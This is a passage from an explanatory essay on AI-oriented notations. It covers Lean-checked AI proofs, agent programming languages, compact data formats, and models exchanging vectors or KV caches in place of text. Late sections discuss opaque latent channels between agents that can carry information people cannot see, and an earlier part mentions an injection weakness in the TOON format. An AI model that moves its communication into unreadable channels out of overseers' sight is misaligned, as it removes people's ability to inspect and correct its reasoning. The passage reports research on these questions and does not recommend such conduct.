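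A program can also score well during the search but perform poorly on new cases. Pelleriti and colleagues retested the winning programs for the contest problems on hidden cases, which the search had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, a program improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden cases.

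Program length and the number of constants are only indirect evidence about readability, because the researchers did not ask programmers to explain early and late versions of the same program. Developers can also reward readability directly. AlphaEvolve has an option to have a language model grade a program's simplicity and to add that grade to the program's score.

### Reusable parts

The search systems described so far mostly keep whole programs. Library-learning systems such as Voyager also keep reusable parts. If those parts are familiar to people, this supports the idea that good abstractions follow from the task.

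DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, alternates between solving problems and looking for fragments that its solutions share. It prefers a library that reduces the total

size of the library + size of all the programs written with it

Suppose ten programs each contain the same 12-symbol fragment. The copies take 120 symbols in total. If the library stores the fragment once and each program calls it with one symbol, the total is 22. If only one program uses the fragment, storing it in the library takes 13 symbols instead of 12, so it isn't worth adding.

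With this method, DreamCoder rediscovered standard tools of functional programming, such as applying the same operation to every item in a list. When given the task of finding physics formulas, it rediscovered basic vector operations. People had drawn the problems and the starting operations from human practice. This is therefore good evidence that compression finds useful human abstractions, but weaker evidence that an unrelated system would use the same ones.

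Language models seem to get less from such libraries. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si studied two systems meant to build libraries while solving mathematics problems. Their 2024 paper, *Library Learning Doesn't*, reports that the systems almost never reused the functions they had stored. The systems improved mainly because they corrected their own mistakes and compared several answers. A language model can rewrite a short function whenever it needs one, so there may be little reason to save it. A large library of proved theorems is more useful, because proving a difficult theorem again takes a lot of work.

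### Proofs in Lean

The prominent computer-checked AI proofs of 2026 are written in Lean, a programming language in which people can state definitions, theorems and proofs. This is a very small example:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := ha.add hb
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that the sum of two even natural numbers is even. The part after it is the proof, which is short because it uses a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Mathlib also defines `Even`.

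A part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof. According to *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), a proof that passes this check is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody has to read the proof itself. People can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and continue, but Lean tracks which theorems depend on it.

People built the library before AI systems could do much of the work. In Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described the effort to translate existing mathematics into Lean. The translation was slow. Floris van Doorn, another mathematician in the field, told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks to formalise, even when all the definitions are available.

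Buzzard began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, at first assuming the mathematics known by about the 1980s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the entire project in eleven days, producing about 14 million lines of checked Lean code.

The new proofs also rely on older human mathematics. The formalisation of the Poincaré conjecture uses Mathlib and follows a 2007 book by John Morgan and Gang Tian. AI agents wrote all the Lean code in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), but they worked from a published proof. For physics, *AxQM* (2026) lists several Lean libraries, along with older work on quantum computing in Coq and Isabelle, which, like Lean, are proof assistants designed by people.

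OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory went beyond translating a known result. The theory describes the forces between certain particles, and mathematicians wanted to know whether its equations define a consistent theory without approximations. In an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI says that its models produced a proof in ordinary language on September 9, 2026, and finished the Lean version on October 16. The proof builds on methods the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

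A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on November 10. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem. They also had a 1,147-page explanation in ordinary language, which they "do not claim to fully understand", but they could accept the result because Lean had checked the steps.

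Lean is useful to AI systems because its Mathlib library gives them definitions and theorems to build on, and its checker gives immediate feedback in training. A human-designed formal language is clearly enough for some extremely strong mathematics, but people chose Lean for these systems. Google DeepMind, for example, built AlphaProof around Lean from the beginning.

### What people still have to read

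With a Lean proof, the work of checking divides between people and software. For the theorem related to MIP\* = RE, a result about quantum computing, it went roughly like this:

1. Lean's kernel checked every step of the proof.
2. An automatic audit looked for unfinished proofs and extra assumptions. It found only the three standard axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses.
3. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched a target statement that the researchers had written down in advance.
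4. The team and one of the authors of the original paper read the target statement and every definition it depends on.

People have to check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, because the proof assistant's kernel cannot. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be correct but mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reviewing whether Lean projects match the mathematics they are supposed to represent.

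This division of work can save a lot of reading, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Someone who checks them doesn't need to know whether a person, a language model or a random search wrote the proof. The checking software also has to be correct. *Lean4Lean*, listed in the bibliography of *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), is a separate implementation of Lean's checker, which makes it less likely that a single programming error goes unnoticed.

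The arguments over the Yang–Mills proof have been about the statement of the theorem. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem does not accept without proof of further properties. The committee was satisfied that the code matched the problem. More correct Lean code would not settle this disagreement over which theorem counts as an answer.

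Definitions can cause the same trouble in less famous work. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that a simple quantum field theory satisfies a particular list of axioms. Woit replied in *Formalization of QFT?* that nobody had doubted this and that physicists have no agreed definition of a quantum field theory. A checker makes the chosen definition explicit, which helps people argue about it, but people still have to choose the definition.

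People may also want an explanation of why a theorem is true, and that explanation may not match the checked proof. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced both a written proof and a Lean version. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two did not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studied only the written proof could have learned an argument that Lean had not checked.

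Lean code can be turned into a readable explanation. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to do this. Such an explanation can start from the argument that Lean checked, but someone still has to make sure that it is faithful to the code.

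## Programming languages and formats designed for AI

Lean and Python were designed for people, and AI systems learned them mostly from what people had written. In 2026, several developers released languages meant for AI agents to write. Such a language helps a model only if the benefits of its design outweigh the model's lack of training on it.

Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, released the programming language NanoLang in January. It has mandatory tests and an unambiguous syntax, and its compiler translates programs into C. Willison (2026), in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a guide to the language and asking it for a program that draws a fractal. The program didn't compile. Willison then gave Claude Code the program and a copy of the NanoLang project, and it searched the examples there until it had a working version.

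Daniel John Morris released ilo, a language for very short code, in February. The documentation of ilo (2026) starts with this Python function:

```
def total(price, quantity, rate):
    sub = price * quantity
    tax = sub * rate
    return sub + tax
```

In ilo, with the two intermediate results renamed `a` and `b`, it becomes:

```
tot p:n q:n r:n>n;a=*p q;b=*a r;+a b
```

The function `tot` takes three numbers and returns a number. Operators come before their values, so `*p q` means *p* × *q*. Morris counts 30 tokens for the Python and 10 for the ilo. He also gives the ilo line as 20 characters, but it has 36, so the token count may be too low as well. Python can be nearly as short with the same names and layout:

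```
def tot(p,q,r):a=p*q;b=a*r;return a+b
```

This line has 37 characters, though only the ilo version states that the inputs are numbers.

Zero, which Chris Tate of the web company Vercel introduced on May 15, focuses on the compiler's output to the agent. According to InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026), each error has a fixed code, such as `NAM003`, and a suggested type of repair, such as declaring a missing name. An agent can request a repair plan as structured data, then accept, edit or reject it. Zero also requires any function that uses the network or the file system to take an input called `World`, so a function's first line shows whether it can reach anything outside the program.

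Since version 0.3.0, agents using Zero no longer normally edit text. The compiler reads a binary file that stores the program as a graph of linked parts, and agents change the graph with commands. The compiler rejects a change if it is invalid or based on an old version of the graph. People can still read a text version, such as this example from Vercel Labs' *Zerolang*:

```
pub fn main(world: World) -> Void raises {
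    check world.out.write("hello from zero\n")
}
```

A person can't read the binary file directly, but it is less opaque than a KV cache because software can turn the graph into text by fixed rules. A person can then edit the text and import it again.

Other developers have made readability the main goal. The description of PLAIN argues that agents now write code and people review it, so every statement in the language follows one English-like pattern. The table sorts these designs by aim:

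| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fewer tokens | ilo leaves out most brackets, keywords and argument names |
| Fewer ambiguities | NanoLang has an unambiguous syntax, and ilo checks before running that every function called exists |
| Better error messages | Zero and ilo return error codes and possible repairs as structured data |
| Easier checking | NanoLang requires tests, Zero shows effects, and PLAIN reads like English |

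These aims can conflict. The ilo manifesto ranks a low total token count above readability, but ilo's formatter can still print an expanded version for human review. All four are therefore agent-oriented interfaces, though ilo takes some effort to read.

### Ronacher's case for new languages

The programmer Armin Ronacher initially thought the huge amount of existing code would entrench current languages. In *A Language For Agents* (Ronacher, 2026), published in February, he explains why he came to expect the opposite.

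Ronacher accepts that agents do much better in languages that are common in their training data, but he thinks tools and stability matter too. Zig is a fairly rare language that changes often, yet agents can use it passably with the right documentation. Swift is common, but agents struggle with the tools for building Apple applications.

Ronacher mainly argues that AI has made code easy to produce. A new language used to need years of work on libraries before it was useful. An agent can now port a library from another language, as one did when he needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript. Designers can also borrow syntax that models have already been trained on.

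Many existing languages save typing at the reader's expense. They let programmers leave out types, so someone reading a few lines may not know whether a value is a number or a piece of text. Willison (2026) resisted explicit types for years because they slowed him down, and finds them more attractive now that an agent does the typing. Ronacher has experimented with going further, and having each function declare what it depends on:

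```
fn issue(sub: UserId, scopes: []Scope) -> Token
    needs { time, rng }
```

This function issues an access token. The second line declares that the function uses the clock and random numbers, so a test can supply a fixed time and a predictable random sequence. The code formatter adds such declarations if the agent leaves them out.

Most of Ronacher's other advice would help people too. He wants names that a simple text search can find and fewer macros (code that generates other code). He expects review to become more important as agents write more code, so he wants a language for agents that people can check too.

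Ronacher relies mainly on his own experience. Easier porting also helps older languages, because agents can add a new language's best features to them. Structured errors are a good example. InfoQ quotes a commenter who points out that compilers have had similar messages for decades. Another commenter expects agents to stay best at the languages that appear most in their training data.

### How much shorter code saves

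*AI Coders Are Among Us* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents SimPy, a version of Python designed for language models. SimPy removes line breaks and most punctuation, and replaces keywords and symbols with single tokens, such as `<ge>` for `>=`. A SimPy program has the same abstract syntax tree (the structure a computer works out from the text before running it) as the Python original, so software can convert programs in either direction.

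SimPy reduced the number of tokens by 13.5% for CodeLlama and 10.4% for GPT-4. CodeGen, a small model, solved 7.32% of 164 programming problems after training on Python and 9.15% after further training on SimPy. The difference is three problems, which suggests that the new grammar didn't make the model worse but is too small to show that it made the model better.

*Token Sugar* (2025) adds shorthand to Python instead of changing the whole grammar. It found 799 common patterns that take many tokens, gave each a shorter form, and trained models on the result. This saved up to 15.1% of tokens with little loss of quality.

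Removing formatting from code reduces the number of tokens without requiring a new language. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary spaces, indentation and line breaks, then asked ten models to fill in missing code. Input tokens fell by 24.5% on average, and accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 scored 79.1% with formatting and 80.0% without it. The study covered Java, C++, C# and Python, but Python benefits less because its indentation and line breaks are part of the syntax.

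The models still wrote formatted code, so output tokens fell by only 2.9%. A clear instruction cut GPT-4o's output by 27.2% in the other three languages without hurting accuracy. Gemini 1.5 sometimes removed spaces that the language requires, and its C++ score fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. Training it on 50 unformatted Java examples reduced its output by 35.9%, with no significant change in accuracy. These are old models, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

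Pan and colleagues also built a converter that takes about 76 milliseconds per sample, so a model could work with compact code while people see the usual layout.

### Replacing JSON

Agents also exchange a great deal of structured data, usually in JSON. JSON repeats the name of each field for every item:

```
{"slides": [{"number": 1, "title": "Intro"},
            {"number": 2, "title": "Results"}]}
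```

Token-Oriented Object Notation (TOON) gives the names once, like the header of a table:

```
slides[2]{number,title}:
  1,Intro
  2,Results
```

Token Reduced Object Notation (TRON) instead defines a named template for items that share a structure. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested both formats in agents, using five open model configurations and four benchmarks. When they changed only what the models read, TOON saved 2% to 18% of tokens and TRON saved up to 27%. Average accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points with TOON and 14 with TRON. TRON saved the most tokens and lost the most accuracy with the same configuration, Qwen3-32B without a reasoning step, so the saving may not be worth the loss.

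Models had more trouble writing the new formats. A single mistake could make a tool call unreadable to the software and force the agent to try again. In three of the four combinations of format and reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B used 8% to 11% more tokens than with JSON. The effects varied by task. With TOON, a Mistral model's score fell from 89% to 53% on one set of tool calls but rose 13 points on another benchmark.

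A model that doesn't know a format also needs instructions, which *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) calls a "prompt tax". If the instructions take 400 tokens and the format saves 20% of the output, the agent has to write 2,000 tokens of data to break even. In the paper's benchmark, plain JSON was the most accurate. Compact formats can also create security problems. Kutschka and Geiger cite work showing that TOON's missing delimiters let an attacker disguise text as new data fields.

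Shorter notation saves much less than a better set of commands, such as the set ANIS built for desktop programs. Morris says Python takes three times as many tokens as ilo over five tasks, but according to ilo's own manifesto, structured compiler output accounts for more of the savings on repeated tasks than any choice of syntax.

### Names that only people need?

In *AI Agents*, the blogger akitaonrails (2026) asked Claude to design a language for models without regard for human readers. Claude proposed storing programs as a syntax tree with notes on each part's purpose, effects and tests, and generating a readable version for people. It also argued that naming conventions exist only to help people, and that a model could work with random identifiers. Ronacher warns against relying on agents' stated preferences and recommends counting the edits and attempts they need.

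Researchers can test Claude's argument by changing the names in a program but not its behaviour. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), for example, a function that adds numbers might be renamed `compute_max`. Models then have to predict what the program will do, which the new name doesn't change.

Models seem to depend on the names used in code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment in which misleading names harmed small code models' performance more than random strings did. It also cites a study in which removing meaningful names severely reduced performance on tasks that require knowing the code's purpose. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed deliberately obscured code and kept wrong names when they were plausible.

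*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites evidence that renaming variables and functions also makes code harder for people to understand, and that experienced programmers use names as clues to the code's purpose. The ilo project found a related problem when agents confused very short names for built-in functions, so it kept longer names such as `default-on-err`.

In the earlier example, `b=*a r` gives the same result as `tax = sub * rate`, but only the Python version shows that the result is a tax. A model can often guess what a value represents from the rest of the program. If it guesses wrong, the mistake may not be visible in the code.

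### A new language taught in the prompt

Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, tested whether a stricter language could beat Python even if a model had never seen it. Anka is a domain-specific language (DSL), a language for one kind of work, in this case transforming tables of data. It has one way to write each operation and requires a name for every intermediate result:

```
FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders
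```

Claude 3.5 Haiku received a guide of about 100 lines and wrote ten programs per task in both Anka and Python. A task counted as solved if at least half of the ten programs were correct. The model solved 95.8% of the tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python. Of the ten tasks with three to five steps, it solved all ten in Anka and six in Python.

Those ten tasks account for the whole advantage. On the other 70 tasks in the published results, Python was very slightly ahead. The benchmark also included 20 tasks designed to trigger common errors, but the results table omits them. In Python, the model often reused a variable name and lost an earlier result. A Python prompt that required a new name for each step might have prevented this, so the experiment doesn't show that a new language was necessary.

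The Anka results show that a model can learn a small, familiar-looking language from a short guide, since 99.9% of the programs had valid syntax. But valid code can still do the wrong thing, and *DSL-Bench* (2026) found a large gap between valid syntax and correct behavior across several DSLs. Performance also differed more between languages than between models.

Documentation matters a great deal when models write in rare languages. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tests models on FORM, a language for long algebraic calculations, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 instructions without documentation. Also without documentation, GLM-5.3 solved 46.9% of 32 self-contained problems that depended less on FORM's idioms. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) describes ways to help models with languages absent from their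 training data, such as retrieving relevant passages from the manual or training further on the language. The agent in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) can browse the documentation and test what it has learned by running code.

### Deliberately strange languages

In March 2026, a model's ability to use an unfamiliar language still looked very limited. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models 80 simple programming problems in languages that people had invented as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character. A program that prints its input looks like this:

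```
,[.,]
```

The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript. In the strange languages, no model solved more than about 11% of the problems, even with documentation and several attempts. Including examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on four of these languages. The agents could edit files and run unlimited local tests. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average, including 98.8% in Brainfuck, where it had solved 2.5% when writing each program in one go. Weaker agents solved far fewer, with Kimi K2.5 averaging 11.3%.

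The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, although nobody had told them to. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed every test.

Sharma and colleagues then varied how the agents could write Brainfuck:

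| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 27 of 80 | 29 of 80 |
| By writing Python | 64 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| By writing JavaScript | 63 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| By writing Rust | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 |

A Brainfuck programmer has to keep track of which memory cell holds each value and where the pointer is. In Python, the agent could name each cell and reuse functions for common operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems with or without a verbal explanation of the strategy. With a small library of helper functions from the stronger agents, it solved 64.

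The agents could choose their method, and the best ones built a human-style language on top of one unlike those people normally use. But they had learned from vast amounts of Python, so their choice doesn't show what a system without that training would do.

### Writing machine code directly

Elon Musk has predicted that AI will soon skip programming languages. At a 2026 all-hands meeting at his company xAI, he said that perhaps by the end of the year "the AI just creates the binary directly" (24/7 Wall St., 2026). A binary is a file of machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. Musk also said that AI could make a more efficient binary than any compiler, according to engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) notes that AI now writes most of the code merged into Anthropic's systems.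 That supports the idea that people will write less code, but the AI is still writing source code rather than binaries.

The Brainfuck experiment is the closest test of writing low-level code directly, and both agents did far better when they worked through a familiar language. Real processors have more convenient instructions than Brainfuck, so models might do better with machine code. AlphaDev has beaten human benchmarks for short sorting routines in assembly, but sorting five values is a much smaller task than writing a word processor.

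Machine code also works only on certain processors. On a Linux PC with an Intel processor, a function that adds two whole numbers can consist of these bytes:

```
8d 04 37 c3
```

On a 64-bit ARM processor, like those in most phones, the same function is:

```
00 00 01 0b c0 03 5f d6
```

An AI system could write a separate version of a program for each processor, but someone would have to test each one. A compiler produces all the versions from the same source code.

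Machine code is also usually much longer than its source. Zero's "hello world" program is three short lines, but InfoQ reported that its binary was about 16,600 bytes. A model that wrote the binary itself would have to get every necessary byte right. It could copy some standard parts, and new tokens for common instructions could shorten the rest. Compilers and related tools already copy standard parts and expand short codes into instructions.

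Binaries are also harder to repair, because adding an instruction can move everything after it, and the addresses that other instructions use must then be updated. An agent could rewrite the whole program after each change, but that would risk new errors in parts that already worked. It could also keep an organised description of the program and rebuild the binary from that, but the description would be source code, even if it looked like no existing language.

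Musk's efficiency claim is more plausible for small pieces of code that run very often. Saving a few instructions in such code can justify a long search for a faster version, and a machine-checked proof could show that this version still gives the right results. For most software, an AI system can get much of the same benefit by improving the compiler, which can speed up every program compiled with it.

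### What more training would change

Many current problems with new languages come from models' lack of practice. Models make syntax errors in TOON and need documentation for FORM partly because they have seen little of either. Training can reduce both problems, and a compiler makes it easy to check practice programs automatically.

A new notation for an existing language is especially easy to teach to AI systems. Sun and colleagues converted a large collection of Python files into SimPy, so nobody had to write new examples. Developers of a language with new features can't convert existing programs as directly, but they can have AI systems translate them and run tests to check the results.

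Training would not remove the differences in length between languages. Even a model that could write every language perfectly would need fewer tokens in SimPy than in Python, and far more in machine code than in source code. Intel machine code would still not run on an ARM processor. Useful error messages would still save effort when a program fails, although better models would need them less often.

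It is less clear whether strict rules like Anka's would still help. They prevented mistakes that Claude 3.5 Haiku made often. SWE-agent's commands similarly helped GPT-4 Turbo avoid common mistakes, but recent models do about as well with the plain shell. Rules that show people what a program can do, such as Zero's declared effects, would be useful even if the model made no mistakes, because a reviewer would still want to know whether a slide editor, for example, can use the network.

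## Models that exchange internal states instead of words

Even the most compact programming language for agents is text, which software can expand for a person to read. Models can also exchange the vectors they compute with instead of text. This is the clearest existing case of an opaque interface, because no fixed rule translates these vectors into words.

### How much a vector can hold

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens chooses one of 100,000 options at each step, so a token carries at most

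log<sub>2</sub> 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens.

A vector would reach that ceiling only if every pattern of bits could occur and the receiving model reacted differently to each one. In practice, many of the vector's numbers vary together, and changing the last digit of one rarely affects what a model writes next.

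A vector also can't contain more information about a text than the text did. A model computes its internal state from its input tokens, so after a 100-token request the state holds at most about 1,660 bits about that request. A second copy of the model could compute the same vector from the same request, so sending the vector would only save computation. A vector might be more useful to a different model, because it can also reflect information that only the sender has. How much of that information is useful depends on the task. For example, the answer to a question with four options takes two bits.

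### Feeding a model's state back to itself

The simplest method involves only one model. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, called theirs Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". When a model reasons in words, its last layer produces a vector *h*, the model uses *h* to choose a token, and the vector for that token becomes the next input. Coconut skips the token:

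written reasoning: *h* → token → vector for that token → next step

Coconut: *h* → next step

Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages:

1. The model learns from problems with written solutions.
2. One or two vectors replace the first written step, and the model learns to predict the rest of the solution.
3. Each later stage replaces another step, until only the answer remains in words.

Training only requires a vector to help predict what comes next, not to reproduce the step it replaced, so the vector may not correspond to anything a person would write.

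The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The tests included school mathematics and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of invented facts.

| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training, blank tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
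| Staged training, nothing instead of vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

In mathematics, models scored ten points higher with the vectors than with blank tokens, so the vectors' content mattered, but written reasoning was still better. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points and generated about 14 tokens instead of 49. But models given the staged training without the vectors did almost as well, so nearly all of that gain came from the training.

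Hao and colleagues could partly read the vectors by making the model continue in words after one of them. In one puzzle, the most likely next step after the first vector had a probability of 0.33. After the second vector, a step on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. The model could still follow several branches after the first vector, whereas writing out a step would have committed it to one.

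Coconut needed human reasoning to learn from. When the researchers skipped the training stages that used it and trained the model directly on vectors, the model solved 14.4% of the mathematics problems, fewer than with no reasoning. This is some evidence against Silver and Sutton's expectation that systems could discover non-human languages, but the test used GPT-2, which is too small a model for the result to be conclusive.

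Later methods stay closer to words. CODI trains a model to match the internal states of one that reasons in text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies CODI in models of up to 4 billion parameters. SoftThinking, described in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), feeds back a weighted mixture of word vectors, such as 70% "Introduction" and 30% "Overview", which a person could read as a list of words and weights.

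### Passing one model's cache to another

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected two different models through their KV caches, the keys and values that each model stores as it reads. It works like this:

1. The sender and the receiver both read the question and build their own caches.
2. Software matches their tokens by turning each of the receiver's tokens back into characters and splitting those the way the sender would. It matches their layers starting from the last.
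3. A trained network, the fuser, combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's own.
4. A learned gate at each layer lets the addition in or keeps it out.
5. The receiver writes its answer using the fused cache.

For layer *n* of the receiver, with cache *C*<sub>*n*</sub>, and the matching layer of the sender, with cache *S*<sub>*n*</sub>, the fused cache is

*C*<sub>*n*</sub> + *F*<sub>*n*</sub>(*C*<sub>*n*</sub>, *S*<sub>*n*</sub>)

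Only the fuser learns, and both models stay as they were.

In a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues showed that the cache for a piece of text can hold information that isn't in the text itself. A model answered 58.4% of questions correctly when it read only the question, and 63.4% when it read some worked examples first. When it read the examples but the researchers deleted the examples' part of the cache before it answered, it still scored 62.3%, so the vectors cached for the question carried most of the benefit of the examples.

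In the main comparison, the sender either wrote the receiver a short analysis of the question or shared its cache. These are the results for two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver:

| Benchmark | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Text message | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 35.5% | 38.4% | 41.0% | 42.9% |
| OpenBookQA (reasoning from facts) | 39.2% | 45.6% | 44.0% | 52.6% |
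| ARC-Challenge (science) | 41.0% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 54.5% |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 32.0% | 40.2% | 35.9% | 41.8% |

Sharing the cache was also much faster. An MMLU-Redux question took 0.45 seconds with a shared cache and 1.60 seconds with text. The difference arose because the sender took 1.31 seconds to write an 80-token message, while the fuser took 0.09 seconds. Fu and colleagues measured this on a single processor, so the times don't include sending a cache between machines. For a 170-token question, Qwen2.5-0.5B's cache takes up about 2 MB, while the text message is a few hundred bytes.

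About nine of the eleven points of accuracy gain didn't depend on a second model's knowledge. When Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as both sender and receiver, the average over the four benchmarks was 46.4%, compared with 48.0% for two different models and 37.0% for the receiver alone. Those nine points probably came from the fuser, which has 478 million trained parameters to the receiver's 596 million. Training the receiver directly on the same data raised its average only to 41.5%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

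The models had no comparable training in exchanging text messages. A fairer test would also train the sender to write useful messages and the receiver to use them.

Very small models also write poor messages. When Fu and colleagues swapped the two models, receiving text lowered the new receiver's MMLU-Redux score from 38.4% to 32.1%, while receiving the shared cache raised it to 43.5%. Today's strongest models write much better messages, so they may lose less by using text. The study included models up to 14 billion parameters, and the relative gains from sharing a cache were smaller for larger receivers.

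### Teams of agents

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines the two approaches in a system called LatentMAS. Each agent reasons in vectors, as in Coconut, then passes its stored keys and values to the next agent. In a team that prepares slides, a planner could pass its work to a writer without producing any notes.

LatentMAS needs no training. A model's last layer produces vectors of a different kind from those its first layer expects, so LatentMAS converts them with a matrix:

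*W*<sub>a</sub> ≈ *W*<sub>out</sub><sup>†</sup> *W*<sub>in</sub>

Here *W*<sub>in</sub> holds the input vectors for the tokens, *W*<sub>out</sub> turns the final state into a score for each token, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix as closely as possible. The conversion uses only weights the model already has.

Work from 2026 has made the exchange simpler but hasn't taken it to frontier scale. CacheFuse, from *Think Before You Speak* (2026), replaces the trained fuser with a weighted average of the two caches:

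*C* = (1 − *α*) *C*<sub>receiver</sub> + *α* *C*<sub>sender</sub>

Sharing caches worked in both directions between larger and smaller models, and the result sometimes outperformed both models. The receiving model also started answering much sooner than it did with text. But the two caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only models that share the Qwen3 tokenizer.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) trained channels between agents built on Dream-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. The channels carried information for the task they were trained on but gave no detectable benefit on other tasks. The researchers have not yet compared the channels with text or measured their speed.

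### Is the receiver using the message?

Adding vectors can change how a model behaves even if they say nothing about the problem. An audit described in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) therefore splits the gain in two. It can be written as

effect of having a message = score with another problem's message − score with none

effect of its content = score with the right message − score with another problem's message

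Suppose a receiver scores 50% alone, 56% with vectors from an unrelated question and 58% with vectors from the right one. Six of the eight points gained then don't depend on what the sender worked out about the question. In the audit, these effects changed sign between model sizes, so a vector message that helps one model may hurt a larger one.

Accuracy without this control is weak evidence of what passed between the models, and so are statistics about the vectors. Fu and colleagues report that fusing raised the effective rank of the receiver's cache, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, from 388 to 395 for keys and from 532 to 560 for values. They interpret the increase as a sign of richer meaning, but random noise could also raise the effective rank.

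### Obstacles and possible solutions

Different models arrange their internal spaces differently, so most pairs need a translator. Connecting ten models pair by pair takes 90 one-way translators, while a common format takes only 20, one into it and one out of it for each model. Some methods avoid building a separate translator for every pair. According to *The Latent Space* (2026), researchers have passed one model's reasoning into another through the input that normally receives images, even when the models came from different families. But a developer who updates a model may still have to check or retrain whatever connects to it. *Beyond tokens* also points out that messages between agents need version numbers, access control and compatibility checks, which a model's private loop does not need.

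Training can also be slow. When a model learns from written reasoning, the whole text is available in advance, so the computer can process every position at once. Coconut has to compute each vector before the next, which takes *n* + 1 passes for *n* vectors. Cache-to-Cache mostly avoids this because both models read a known text, and LatentMAS and CacheFuse avoid training altogether.

Errors are harder to trace when models exchange vectors instead of text. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the sender misunderstood a question and misled the receiver. If the message had been text, an engineer could have read it. To investigate a vector, the engineer can swap messages between problems, switch off individual layers, or make the model continue in words, as Hao and colleagues did. These methods can locate a fault, but they take more work than reading a sentence and may miss part of what the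 vector contains. Drexler's proposed graphs of vectors would keep some of the structure readable.

Fu and colleagues suggest that sharing caches could improve privacy, since the models exchange no explicit text. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* warns against relying on this, because a vector can encode sensitive information that people can't see.

Since ordinary software can't read vectors, the last agent still has to write its tool call as text. A coding agent spends much of its time running commands and reading their output, so vectors would replace little of its text. They could help more when several models work on the same long document before any of them acts.

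### Two stories about secret languages

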